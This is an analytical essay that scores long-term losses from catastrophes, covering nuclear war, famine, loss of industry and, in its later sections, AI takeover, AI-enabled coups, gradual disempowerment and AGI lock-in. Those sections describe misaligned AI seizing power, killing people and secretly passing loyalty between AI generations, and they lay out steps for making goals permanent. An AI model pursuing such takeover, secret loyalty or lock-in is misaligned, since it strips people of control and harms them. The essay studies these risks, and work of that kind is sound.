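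Another reply is that most actions can have negligible long-term effects as long as a few have very large ones. Thorstad answers that people know of only a few of the options open to them, so they may not consider the best ones. Greaves and MacAskill propose funding research to find better options. Whether that works depends on how likely the research is to find them.

### If only survival persists

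Suppose the washing-out objection is right about everything except extinction. MacAskill and Assadi point out in their Forethought paper that this still wouldn't justify Maxipok, under which we should also prevent permanent tyrannies and other catastrophes that leave survivors. If the effects of those catastrophes would fade too, the right rule is to maximize the probability that *human-originating civilization* survives. They call this rule Max-PS.

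The difference would matter in practice for AI alignment, which Ord's book *The Precipice* lists as the highest priority. If AI killed every human and built a society of its own, human-originating civilization would still survive, so Max-PS gives no reason to prevent that outcome. People who expect every dictator's values to fade but an AI's values to endure need to explain why, and in doing so they would concede that something besides extinction can last.

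MacAskill and Assadi reject the objection because they think *lock-in*, in which civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is reasonably likely this century. One reason is that AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely. They also suggest that the distances between stars would make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so the first groups to settle space might keep their territory and their values forever. Nobody has experienced such a conflict, so this argument is a reason to take permanence seriously but not strong evidence for it.

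If lock-in is coming, damage doesn't need to last for thousands of years by itself, because lock-in could make it permanent. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator is at first secure in power for only ten years. The dictator uses that time to find a way to rule for twenty more, and by then has AI that can make the regime permanent.

How much this matters depends on how soon lock-in happens. Suppose a 5% loss fades with a mean life of 100 years, and lock-in makes whatever remains of it permanent. If lock-in has a 1% chance of happening each year, on average half of the loss remains when it happens, so the expected permanent loss is 2.5%. If the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected permanent loss is about 0.45%, and if it is 1 in 100,000, about 0.005%.

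## What numbers have researchers put on the loss?

The 5% loss in these examples is invented. Some of the most detailed attempts to estimate a real figure come from David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They needed a loss fraction for each catastrophe to work out whether preparing for a global famine would do more for the distant future than AI safety research.

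### Counting more than failed recovery

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger (2018) revised a 2017 model in which a nuclear war could harm the distant future only by causing civilization to collapse and never recover. The 2018 version added two other ways. The trauma of the disaster might make later catastrophes, such as global totalitarianism, more likely, or the survivors might have worse values, which AGI could then make permanent.

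Either could happen in a world that had rebuilt its population and technology. Under the 2017 version, the brutal states of the imagined war would therefore have had a loss fraction of zero, as long as they rebuilt. That version covered only *R*, the chance of recovery, in the loss-fraction formula, while the 2018 version also covered *S* and *Q*.

Preparing for famine looked about ten times better relative to AI safety than it had in 2017, and Denkenberger attributes most of the increase to the wider definition of loss. The increase came even though a correction to the AI half of the model doubled the estimated value of AI safety work.

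### What the survey measured

Denkenberger asked 31 researchers of global catastrophic risk for a single percentage instead of estimating the three factors separately. Seven replied, including himself. On average, they thought a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 17%. For a disaster that suddenly cut world food production by 10%, the average was 5%.

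The figures were much higher four years later. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, reported eight replies from 32 researchers, with averages of 42% for the war and 13% for the food shortfall. One extra reply can't explain the change, because raising the average of seven answers from 17% to 42% would take an eighth answer of 217% (8 × 42 − 7 × 17). Either some people changed their answers or different people replied. The later answers about nuclear war ranged from roughly 1% to 90%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one respondent believed.

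The survey question listed several ways a catastrophe could reduce humanity's potential, including extinction, permanent loss of industry or cities, and worse values. The answers are therefore loss fractions for the war as a whole, and they include the chance that it kills everyone. If *L* is the overall loss fraction and *q* is the chance that the war causes extinction, the loss given that humanity survives is

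(*L* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Excluding a 5% chance of extinction lowers the survey's 42% to 39%, but it would lower Sandberg's own estimate for nuclear war from 7% to about 2%. A low answer doesn't show whether the respondent worried mainly about extinction or about lasting damage.

Four of the eight respondents had links to ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that such people may overestimate the harm from nuclear war and the value of their own remedies. They also note that asking for "the reduction" in humanity's potential presupposes one. They suggest that future work use better ways of consulting experts, such as the Delphi method, in which people revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers and reasons.

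One set of answers in the 2018 survey looks too generous to ALLFED. On average, respondents estimated that its work had already reduced the long-term harm from a 10% food shortfall by 5%. When a reader asked how papers and workshops could have achieved that, Denkenberger replied that the averages were a little high, but that governments might find the papers online after a disaster and realize that cooperation could feed everyone.

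For comparison, the 2022 paper cites estimates by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, which put the loss at 30% for nuclear war and about 20% for extreme climate change. These are also judgments, so they don't provide an independent check on the survey.

The figure for smaller food shortages is the hardest to believe. One of the survey's examples was an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. An average loss of 13% means that a similar eruption today would destroy about an eighth of the future's value. The researchers' explanation is that hunger could lead to instability and then to nuclear war, which was impossible in 1816. But they also assume a 3% chance of such a shortfall every year. If that rate continued for a century, the expected loss would be

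1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.13)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 32%.

Adding nuclear war, with a 0.6% chance each year and a 42% loss if it happens, raises the total loss to almost half of the future's value. The same paper puts the loss from AI over a century at only about 5%, yet it describes AI as the more important problem. Sandberg's estimate of the loss from a 10% shortfall avoids this contradiction. It is 0.03%, less than 1/400 of the survey average.

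### From a loss fraction to a comparison with AI safety

Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for five to ten years after a nuclear war, and the world stores only about half a year's worth of food. Denkenberger and his colleagues study *resilient foods*, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They asked how much good it would do to spend up to about $100 million on planning and research so that governments could produce these foods quickly.

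They used a *Monte Carlo model*, in which a computer picks a value for each uncertain input from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible results rather than one number. One version of the model uses the survey answers and Denkenberger's estimates, and the other uses Sandberg's estimates. The table gives the average inputs.

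| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss fraction for nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss fraction for a 10% shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss from war that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the loss from a shortfall that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |
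| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Time the preparations remain useful | 20 years | about 75 years |

The benefit of being prepared for one year is the chance of each disaster times its loss fraction times the share of the loss that preparation prevents, summed over the disasters. For nuclear war, the survey version gives 0.006 × 0.42 × 0.30, or 0.076% of the future's value. For smaller food shortfalls, it gives 0.03 × 0.13 × 0.30, or 0.117%. The total is about 0.19% a year, and about 60% of it comes from the doubtful estimate for food shortfalls. In Sandberg's version the total is only 0.007%, almost all of it from nuclear war.

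Multiplying by the number of years and dividing by the cost gives a rough benefit per dollar. The full model also makes some small deductions, including one for *moral hazard*, the possibility that governments would keep larger nuclear arsenals if they knew people could survive the famine.

The AI half of the model starts with the roughly 5% expected loss. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of catastrophes. An extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and brings others into the field, for a total of 2.3 additional researchers on average. The comparison is with an extra dollar for AI safety after the field has spent $3 billion.

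In the model, returns on spending are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total does the same amount of good. ALLFED and its researchers had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods, so the next dollar would do about 100 times as much good as the hundred-millionth. In the results below, the ratio is the average benefit of a dollar spent on resilient foods divided by the average benefit of a dollar spent on AI safety. The confidence is the probability, within the model, that the dollar spent on resilient foods does more good.

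| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Ratio, survey version | Confidence, survey version | Ratio, Sandberg's version | Confidence, Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average dollar of the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Hundred-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The 98% confidence assumes that the model is right. The researchers say that doubts about the model, and about anyone's ability to predict the distant future, greatly reduce their overall confidence. For example, they treat nuclear war and AI as though neither affected the other, although a war could delay AGI or prevent people from ever building it.

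The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published several documents about the paper in May 2023. They include *Evaluation 1* by Bates; *Evaluation 3* by Janzwood; Taylor's overview of the ratings, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*; and the researchers' reply, *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*.

### If the loss is smaller

The benefit of preparation is proportional to the loss fractions, so halving both fractions halves every ratio, but the confidence falls more slowly. The next table shows the effect on the hundred-millionth dollar. The new confidences are approximate because they are calculated as if the results on each side followed a lognormal distribution with the published range.

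| Loss fractions for both food disasters | Ratio, survey version | Confidence, survey version | Ratio, Sandberg's version | Confidence, Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Halved | 3 | 77% | 2 | 88% |
| Cut tenfold | 0.6 | 57% | 0.4 | 66% |

In the last row, food preparation probably does more good than AI safety but does less good on average. This can happen because AI safety research is extraordinarily effective in a few of the model's samples, which raises its average a great deal without making it the better option very often. Denkenberger and his colleagues consider the confidences more robust than the ratios, and they are right that a few extreme samples can distort an average. But someone who wants to maximize expected value has to care about averages, so a confidence above 50% isn't enough to justify the spending.

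The next dollar still looks worthwhile after a tenfold cut, with ratios of 40 and 10. So the case for spending the first few million dollars doesn't depend on accepting a 42% loss, though the case for spending the whole $100 million might. Replacing only the survey's 13% for smaller shortages with Sandberg's 0.03% lowers the survey version's ratio for the hundred-millionth dollar from 6 to about 2.

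The researchers ran their own test by moving several inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once. They had to move three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's to make AI safety a better use of the next dollar than food. This is reassuring about the inputs, but the test can't reveal a mistake in the model's structure.

### Why the AI comparison is out of date

The AI half of the model is now mainly of historical interest. The 2022 paper used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as its example of how general AI had become. It put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, spread the risk from AI over a century, and measured safety work by the number of human researchers. Counting people no longer measures safety work well, because today's AI systems can do a substantial amount of research themselves.

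Faster progress in AI would also reduce the value of food preparations. The researchers expected those preparations to stop mattering once AGI arrived, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better protection against famine. If the preparations were useful for only five years, the survey version's ratio for the hundred-millionth dollar would fall from 6 to 1.5, and Sandberg's from 4 to less than 0.3. If the expected loss from AI were 20% rather than 5%, all the ratios would be a quarter as large.

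Other changes could favour food. For example, if AI safety has more money than the model assumed, an extra dollar for it achieves less. The published ratios therefore shouldn't guide spending today, but the loss fractions for nuclear war may still be useful because they don't depend on the cost of hiring AI researchers.

### Loss of electricity and industry

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) applies the same method to disasters that shut down power grids. Possible causes include an extreme solar storm, cyberattacks, and nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere, which create an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electrical equipment. A severe pandemic could also keep so many people away from work that power stations had to close. Without electricity most industry would stop, and farms would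 run short of fuel and fertilizer.

The proposed remedy was a network of shortwave radios with backup power, tested instructions for making hand tools and animal-drawn vehicles, and plans for moving people closer to food. Denkenberger estimated the cost at $30 million and Sandberg at $50 million.

To estimate the loss fraction, the researchers polled people who had just heard a presentation on the subject at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. On average, respondents estimated that a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's potential by 16%. Sandberg estimated 7%.

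The 16% depends heavily on how the researchers converted the answers into numbers. People chose among four ranges, and half chose the highest, 10% to 100%. The researchers recorded each of those answers as 30%, roughly the geometric mean of 10% and 100%. Those answers account for 15 of the 16 percentage points. The average would have been about 6% if everyone in that half had meant 10%, and above 50% if they had all meant 100%.

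The poll didn't cover a disaster that disabled only a tenth of the world's industry, so Denkenberger's version used the 13% from the survey about food shortages. The text of the paper gives Sandberg's estimate for this case as 0.4%, but the list of inputs gives a range of 0.001% to 0.1%, which averages about 0.03% and fits the published results better.

In the version based on the poll, the last dollar of the programme did 20 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, with 88% confidence. In Sandberg's version, the ratio was 0.05, with 50% confidence. Cutting the loss fractions tenfold would reduce these ratios to 2 and 0.005. Much of the gap between the versions comes from their loss fractions, especially the one for losing a tenth of industry, which is 13% in the poll version and about 0.03% in Sandberg's. That case supplies more than half of the benefit in the poll version. The poll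 also implied that preparation would prevent 40% of the loss from a global shutdown, whereas Sandberg expected it to prevent 3%.

The paper also gives a reason why a longer collapse might do less damage to values. People who lost their industry would take much longer to build AGI, and the bad values that the disaster had encouraged might fade before then. A war that left the technology intact would leave less time for those values to fade.

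### The chance of reaching the stars

Another approach is to estimate the steps of recovery separately rather than the whole loss at once. The forum series *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats extinction and the stages mentioned earlier as a set of states. Those stages run from preindustrial life, through a dangerous period of advanced technology, to the settlement of other stars. Each state has *transition probabilities*, the chances of moving from it to each of the others. The loss from a setback is how much it lowers the chance of ever settling other stars.

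Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity is in the dangerous period. It has a 60% chance of settling other stars, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of falling back to preindustrial life. After a collapse, it has a 90% chance of returning to the dangerous period, where it faces the same odds again. If *s* is the chance of eventually reaching the stars from the dangerous period, then

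*s* = 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 × *s*,

which gives *s* = 0.60/0.73, or about 82%. A preindustrial society's chance is 90% of that, or about 74%. A collapse therefore costs about 8 percentage points. If success is worth the same whenever it comes and everything else is worth nothing, the loss fraction is 10%.

The loss is larger if later attempts are harder, perhaps because earlier generations have used up the best fuel and minerals. Suppose that each time humanity returns to the dangerous period, its chance of going straight on to the stars is 50% rather than 60%, and its chance of extinction is 20% rather than 10%. A preindustrial society's chance of eventual success is then about 62%, compared with 78% for humanity today. Under these assumptions, a single collapse has a loss fraction of about 21%, even though the chance of rebuilding industry is still 90%.

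The series uses this reasoning to argue that "unrecoverable" is a matter of degree. Survivors of a collapse nearly always have some chance of recovery, but definitions of existential catastrophe often put unrecoverable collapse in the same category as extinction, as if every collapse either allowed recovery or ruled it out. In the simpler version of the example, a 90% chance of recovery means a 10% loss, a 50% chance means a 50% loss, and a 1% chance means a 99% loss, with no point at which a collapse suddenly becomes unrecoverable. Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a narrow way out illustrates the same point for political systems.

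Dividing the future into states makes people say where they think recovery would fail, which the one-number survey didn't. The method's weakness is that it counts every civilization that reaches the stars as an equal success, so a tyranny that settled the galaxy would show no loss. In the loss-fraction formula, such a model estimates *R* and *S* but sets *Q* to 1. Splitting the final state into better and worse versions would fix this, but someone would then have to judge how much worse a galactic tyranny is and how likely one would be after a catastrophe.

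### The figures compared

The table puts the estimates on the same scale, where 100% is the loss from extinction. Each judgment includes whatever chance of extinction the person making it had in mind.

| Catastrophe | Source | Loss fraction | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 2018 survey, 7 replies | 17% | Judgment |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 2022 paper's survey, 8 replies | 42% | Judgment |
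| Full-scale nuclear war | 80,000 Hours | 30% | Judgment |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Sandberg | 7% | Judgment |
| Sudden 10% food shortfall | 2018 survey | 5% | Judgment |
| Sudden 10% food shortfall | 2022 paper's survey | 13% | Judgment |
| Sudden 10% food shortfall | Sandberg | 0.03% | Judgment |
| Extreme climate change | 80,000 Hours | About 20% | Judgment |
| Global loss of industry | Conference poll | 16% | Judgment, converted from ranges |
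| Global loss of industry | Sandberg | 7% | Judgment |
| Loss of a tenth of industry | Denkenberger and colleagues | 13% | Borrowed from the food survey |
| Loss of a tenth of industry | Sandberg | About 0.03% | Judgment |
| Collapse that leaves survivors | Rodriguez | 0.01% to 3% | Derived from her odds of recovery |

Rodriguez's figure is so much lower partly because it covers only natural extinction before industry returns. If the survey respondents were as optimistic as she was about rebuilding, nearly all of their 42% must come from risks she left out, such as human-made dangers and worse values, or from the chance that the war itself kills everyone. Evidence about crops, coal and libraries would then do little to settle the disagreement. The respondents would need to estimate how likely a rebuilt world is to destroy itself or be badly governed forever.

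## How should AI-driven changes that people survive be scored?

After a nuclear war, people would still decide what to rebuild and how to live, even if badly. Advanced AI could change who makes those decisions. A few people might use it to take control of everyone else, or humanity might lose control to the AI systems. Either change could remove most of the future's value without destroying a single city.

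The loss fraction works for these changes too, as long as the baseline for each one is the future we should expect if it doesn't happen. That future still includes AI and has dangers of its own.

| What happens | Baseline | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control and people live on | People keep control of advanced AI | Only if the AI lets them |
| AI replaces humanity and builds a civilization | A civilization run by people or by successors they choose | No |
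| A small group uses AI to rule permanently | Power stays divided among many people and institutions | Perhaps at first, while the group still needs other people |
| People gradually lose influence | AI does most of the work, but people still direct it | Yes at first, then less and less |
| AI helps cause a war, pandemic or infrastructure failure, and society rebuilds | The same world without the disaster, including its later dangers from AI | Mostly |

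A loss fraction of 1 has to mean here that no civilization follows ours, because AI could kill every human and carry on building.

### AI takes control and people live on

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

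More than half of that 25% comes from industrial growth. An AI expanding its industry very quickly might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks it could probably spare people by slowing the expansion by less than a month and giving up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He sees about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to do this, perhaps because its training left it with some concern for people, or because aliens who care about such things might reward it. He also sees a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because rival AI systems were racing each other. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that the motive exists and is enough.

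One reader would put the chance that the AI cares about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, partly because training good enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. Using 15% instead of 85% for that chance lowers the 70% figure to 12%.

This disagreement matters a great deal to people alive today but much less to the long-term score. If people kept a billionth of the resources, and value rises in proportion to resources, even perfect human lives would add only about a billionth of what the future could have been worth. The future's value would depend almost entirely on what the AI did with the rest. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi compare such survivors to giant pandas, which people have chosen to conserve. They count the outcome as an existential catastrophe if the rest of the AI's future has almost no value.

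People who think value has a low ceiling should disagree. The common-sense utopia described earlier contains only 100 billion people at a time, so if the AI left humanity free and prosperous on Earth, much of that utopia's value might remain. But Greenblatt warns that an AI with only a slight motive to preserve people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or keep them only as computer copies.

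### AI replaces humanity and builds a civilization

In his comment on the GiveWell post, Carl Shulman judged that an AI catastrophe was substantially more likely to end humanity than to end technological civilization. The long-term loss then depends on how valuable the AI's civilization is and on whether it survives. In symbols,

loss fraction = 1 − (*a* × *s*),

where

- *a* is the value of the AI's civilization if it survives later dangers, relative to the value of the baseline civilization if that survives
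- *s* is its chance of surviving those dangers, relative to the baseline civilization's chance

If the AI's civilization were half as valuable (*a* = 0.5) and 80% as likely to survive (*s* = 0.8), the loss fraction would be 60%. This fraction measures only long-term value, and killing eight billion people would be a monstrous wrong even if *a* and *s* were both 1.

Most of the disagreement is about *a*. At the low end, the AI might use the universe's resources for something that nobody has reason to value. Greenblatt expects the future after a takeover to be much less good, though he gives no figure. Tom Davidson is more hopeful in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He expects the AI's goals to be recognizable and broadly good by human standards, because developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and because people and AI seem to use similar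 concepts. His main worry is that future systems will do most of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward productivity rather than kindness. He thinks such an AI might waste large parts of the future, but he still expects it would create a great deal of value.

At the high end, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that *a* could be close to 1 for a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare regardless of whose it is. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a civilization of satisfied AIs could be worth as much as a civilization of satisfied humans. The post concludes that work on alignment is plausibly neutral from this point of view. It acknowledges that the argument is much weaker if alignment makes future beings more likely to be conscious, but says this claim needs proof.

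The request is fair, but a claim of neutrality needs evidence just as much. Until someone has that evidence, an estimate of *a* has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the AI's civilization has a 50% chance of being conscious, and is worth 60% of the baseline if conscious and nothing otherwise. Then *a* is 0.30, and the loss is 70% if both civilizations are equally likely to survive. Raising the chance of consciousness to 90% lowers the loss to 46%.

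MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) complicates the use of human extinction as a benchmark, because another civilization might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as a human civilization, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

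An AI that took over might also prevent another civilization from replacing ours. Suppose the human future is worth 100 and there is a 75% chance that an equally good civilization would replace it. The expected loss from human extinction by disease would then be 25. If an AI civilization worth 30 excluded all others, the loss would be 70, almost three times as large. MacAskill's probabilities are guesses about events we have at most one example of, but we still need to say what extinction would leave behind before using it as a benchmark. A scale from 0 to 1 also can't score an AI civilization that is worse than nothing.

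### A small group uses AI to rule permanently

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing them all.

They describe three routes to power, which could be combined. A head of state might openly order military AI to put his commands above the law. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to him, and have each generation of AI pass the loyalty to the next. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. Controlling only part of the army might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Someone who seized power in the leading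 AI country could then try to dominate the world.

Davidson considers this risk about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. In his earlier essay, he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, because a person willing to seize the world is more likely than most to be cruel or vengeful, and an AI with strange goals would have no reason for sadism. He also expects the AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

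There are also good arguments that a human takeover would be better, and Davidson gives several of them himself. Most people like happiness, friendship and games, so we have some idea of what a human ruler might want, but we know much less about the goals of future AI. If an AI has seized power, its training has already failed in at least one important way. A human ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals might also have less reason to hurt anyone. One participant in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that earlier debates, including some at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had concluded that a human takeover was probably better. That conclusion still seems reasonable, because the good behavior of current AI systems seems like weak evidence of how an AI would behave after overthrowing every government.

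MacAskill adds that dictators don't have to defend their moral views against criticism, which makes those views less likely to improve. A dictator could still choose to reflect or give up power, so a takeover needn't settle the future completely.

The loss also depends on what would have happened without the coup. Davidson had said that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader of the coups report replied that, on those figures, a coup might be good news. If a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover loses all of it, then a coup that removes a 20% chance of AI takeover raises the expected value from 80% to 90%.

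Another participant answered that a successful coup suggests an AI takeover was less likely all along. If the systems were able to take over a country and still handed power to the person giving the orders, alignment was probably going well. Suppose the 20% risk is an average of two equally likely worlds, one where alignment is easy and the risk is 2%, and one where it is hard and the risk is 38%. If human coups succeed only in the easy world, a coup replaces a future worth 98% with one worth 90%, so the apparent gain of 10 points is really a loss of 8.

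That answer isn't decisive, because a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead while the figurehead was useful. But this would effectively be an AI takeover, so it gives no reason to welcome the coup.

### People gradually lose influence

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence governments and the economy by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems depend on human work and thought. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence could weaken, even if AI improves only in small steps.

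David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if every AI system followed the wishes of some person or group. Civilization might still move towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for growth's sake. Wiblin's summary of the interview quotes him comparing humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned land and had political connections, but mostly failed to share in the enormous new source of wealth.

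The comparison with aristocrats shows how a powerful group can lose its position without a war, but many people would say the world improved when aristocrats lost theirs. Whether humanity's decline is a loss depends on what replaces its influence. Suppose people end up directing 30% of civilization's resources, and each unit of the rest does a fifth as much good as it would under human direction. Then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%, of the value remains, and the loss fraction is 56%. If the rest does four-fifths as much good, the loss fraction is only 14%. In either case, people might be richer than they are today.

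If people were gradually losing influence to companies and AI systems, they could at first reverse the loss by passing laws or taxing those gaining power. Later they might still be able to vote but have no way to make the government obey the result. This makes the loss hard to date. An analyst could count it from the point at which people could no longer regain their influence, and treat earlier losses of influence as raising the probability of reaching that point. If the decline ends in a coup or an AI takeover, the analyst should count the final loss only once.

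The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he was unsure what to think of the argument. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, accepts the problem but finds no good solution, because every known option seems horrible. Aligned AI might still help if people used it early enough to protect elections, property or basic rights, since the technology that could make a dictator permanent could also make those protections permanent.

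### How AI could make arrangements permanent

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. The process has five steps:

1. **Record the goals in a mind.** The authors of a written constitution can't answer questions that arise after their deaths. An AI could learn their intentions in detail, including how they would handle unusual cases, and then judge new ones.
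2. **Make exact copies.** Parents never pass their values on perfectly, but computers can copy digital information and correct the errors, so the millionth copy can be identical to the first.
3. **Store backups far apart.** If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in that year would be 1 in 10²⁰. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would be a serious threat.
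4. **Check against the original.** AI systems have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. The institution could regularly restart an unaltered copy and ask it to judge what the others were doing. It could also give several copies different summaries of the same problem and take a majority vote.
5. **Enforce the result.** A power that dominated the world could use loyal AI for its army, police and industry. It would then have no need of people who might rebel, and could stop anyone from building a rival force.

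The last step might require surveillance of everyone on Earth. When the essay was written, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. That would have been unaffordable, but a hundredfold fall in price would reduce it to $880 a year. The essay cites estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every ten years.

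A single world power isn't strictly necessary. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build all of their military and police AI to enforce it, if each could inspect the other's systems. He also describes how rulers or their values could outlast a human lifetime. If Stalin could have made AI copies of himself, he could have filled the government and army with them. Future rulers might design citizens, whether AI or biological, who sincerely supported them. Such a regime wouldn't need secret police, so an observer looking for signs of oppression might find none.

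Milder decisions could also become permanent, such as those about the legal rights of digital beings, which MacAskill and Assadi mention. If conscious AIs eventually outnumber people by a million to one, a law that lets their owners mistreat them could do more harm than any human tyranny, even though human life would go on as normal.

### The first division of space

If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Assadi suggest, the first division of space could last even without a dictator or an AI constitution. MacAskill considers several ways to divide the stars. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups would get nearly everything, and an auction would favour the richest. A planned division could also go wrong if the people in charge followed a bad principle.

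This could happen soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the other galaxies within reach, would use only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base.

Suppose two blocs settle space, and one creates 2 units of value per star while the other creates 1. If they divide the stars equally, the average is 1.5 units per star. If the better bloc gets only 40% of the stars, the average is 1.4, a permanent loss of almost 7%. This could happen without anyone dying or living under a tyrant. Later trade could shrink the loss, but only if the better bloc had something the other wanted.

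### Objections to permanence

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible. Finnveden and his co-authors don't claim that anyone will build such an institution, and they admit that most people might not want to make a choice they could never revise. The five steps also require AI that reliably does what its makers intend. If nobody works out how to build such AI, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.

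They are least sure about changes in the AI's goals. A ban on "cruelty" might change meaning for a system that had learned a lot about minds. They think an institution could probably prevent such drift, if necessary by banning philosophy or halting technological progress, but they have no proof that they have thought of every cause. They give at least a 20% chance that a society could be made stable for trillions of years, and are much more confident about millions. Aliens are the most likely threat to the longer period. They also worry that centralized computer systems on Earth might be vulnerable to a single devastating hack.

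The history of dictatorships gives another reason for doubt. The essay mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power for only about four more years, because invasions, coups and revolutions bring down most of them first. A lasting regime would have to prevent all of these. Supporters of the lock-in argument reply that AI could do so, but nobody has seen this happen.

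In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. He calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

MacAskill answers the historical objection by comparing the world to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change. But we know the ball will stop because we understand friction, and we don't know whether anything similar acts on civilizations.

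His stronger argument is that rulers can use a short period of security to arrange a longer one, like the dictator in the earlier example who is at first safe for only ten years. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of collapse falls. Suppose each period of rule is twice as long as the last, and the first carries a 20% risk of collapse. If the risk halves with each new period, the regime has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 20% per period, the regime will eventually collapse, and its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 11%.

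MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Most of the fall would come from events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. If the future could only be excellent or worthless, for example, a one-in-three chance that this century settles which it will be, with nothing learned otherwise, would reduce the expected variance by a third. Some of those settled futures would be good, so the estimate isn't the fraction of the future's value that would be lost. He supports it partly with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which in 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, but these forecasts don't cover what people would do with AGI or how long the results would last.

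### A disaster from which society rebuilds

AI could also help people start a war, make a disease or shut down power grids without anyone permanently losing control of the AI. An analyst can score such a disaster with *R*, *S* and *Q* from the loss-fraction formula.

*S*, the relative chance of surviving later risks, deserves special attention because the survivors would soon face AI again. Beckstead objects that people learn from warning shots mainly about the danger that hurt them. That objection is weaker here because, if AI causes the disaster and is also the greatest remaining danger, a lesson mainly about AI might be what the survivors need.

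Suppose *R* is 0.99, *Q* is 0.97, and the later risk of an AI catastrophe that destroys all of the future's value would have been 20% without the disaster. If fear of another disaster cuts that risk to 15%, *S* is 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06. The product of the three factors is 1.02, so the long-term future is 2% better than it would have been. If the risk falls only to 18%, the future is 1.6% worse. The disaster has no net effect on the future's value if the risk falls to about 16.7%.

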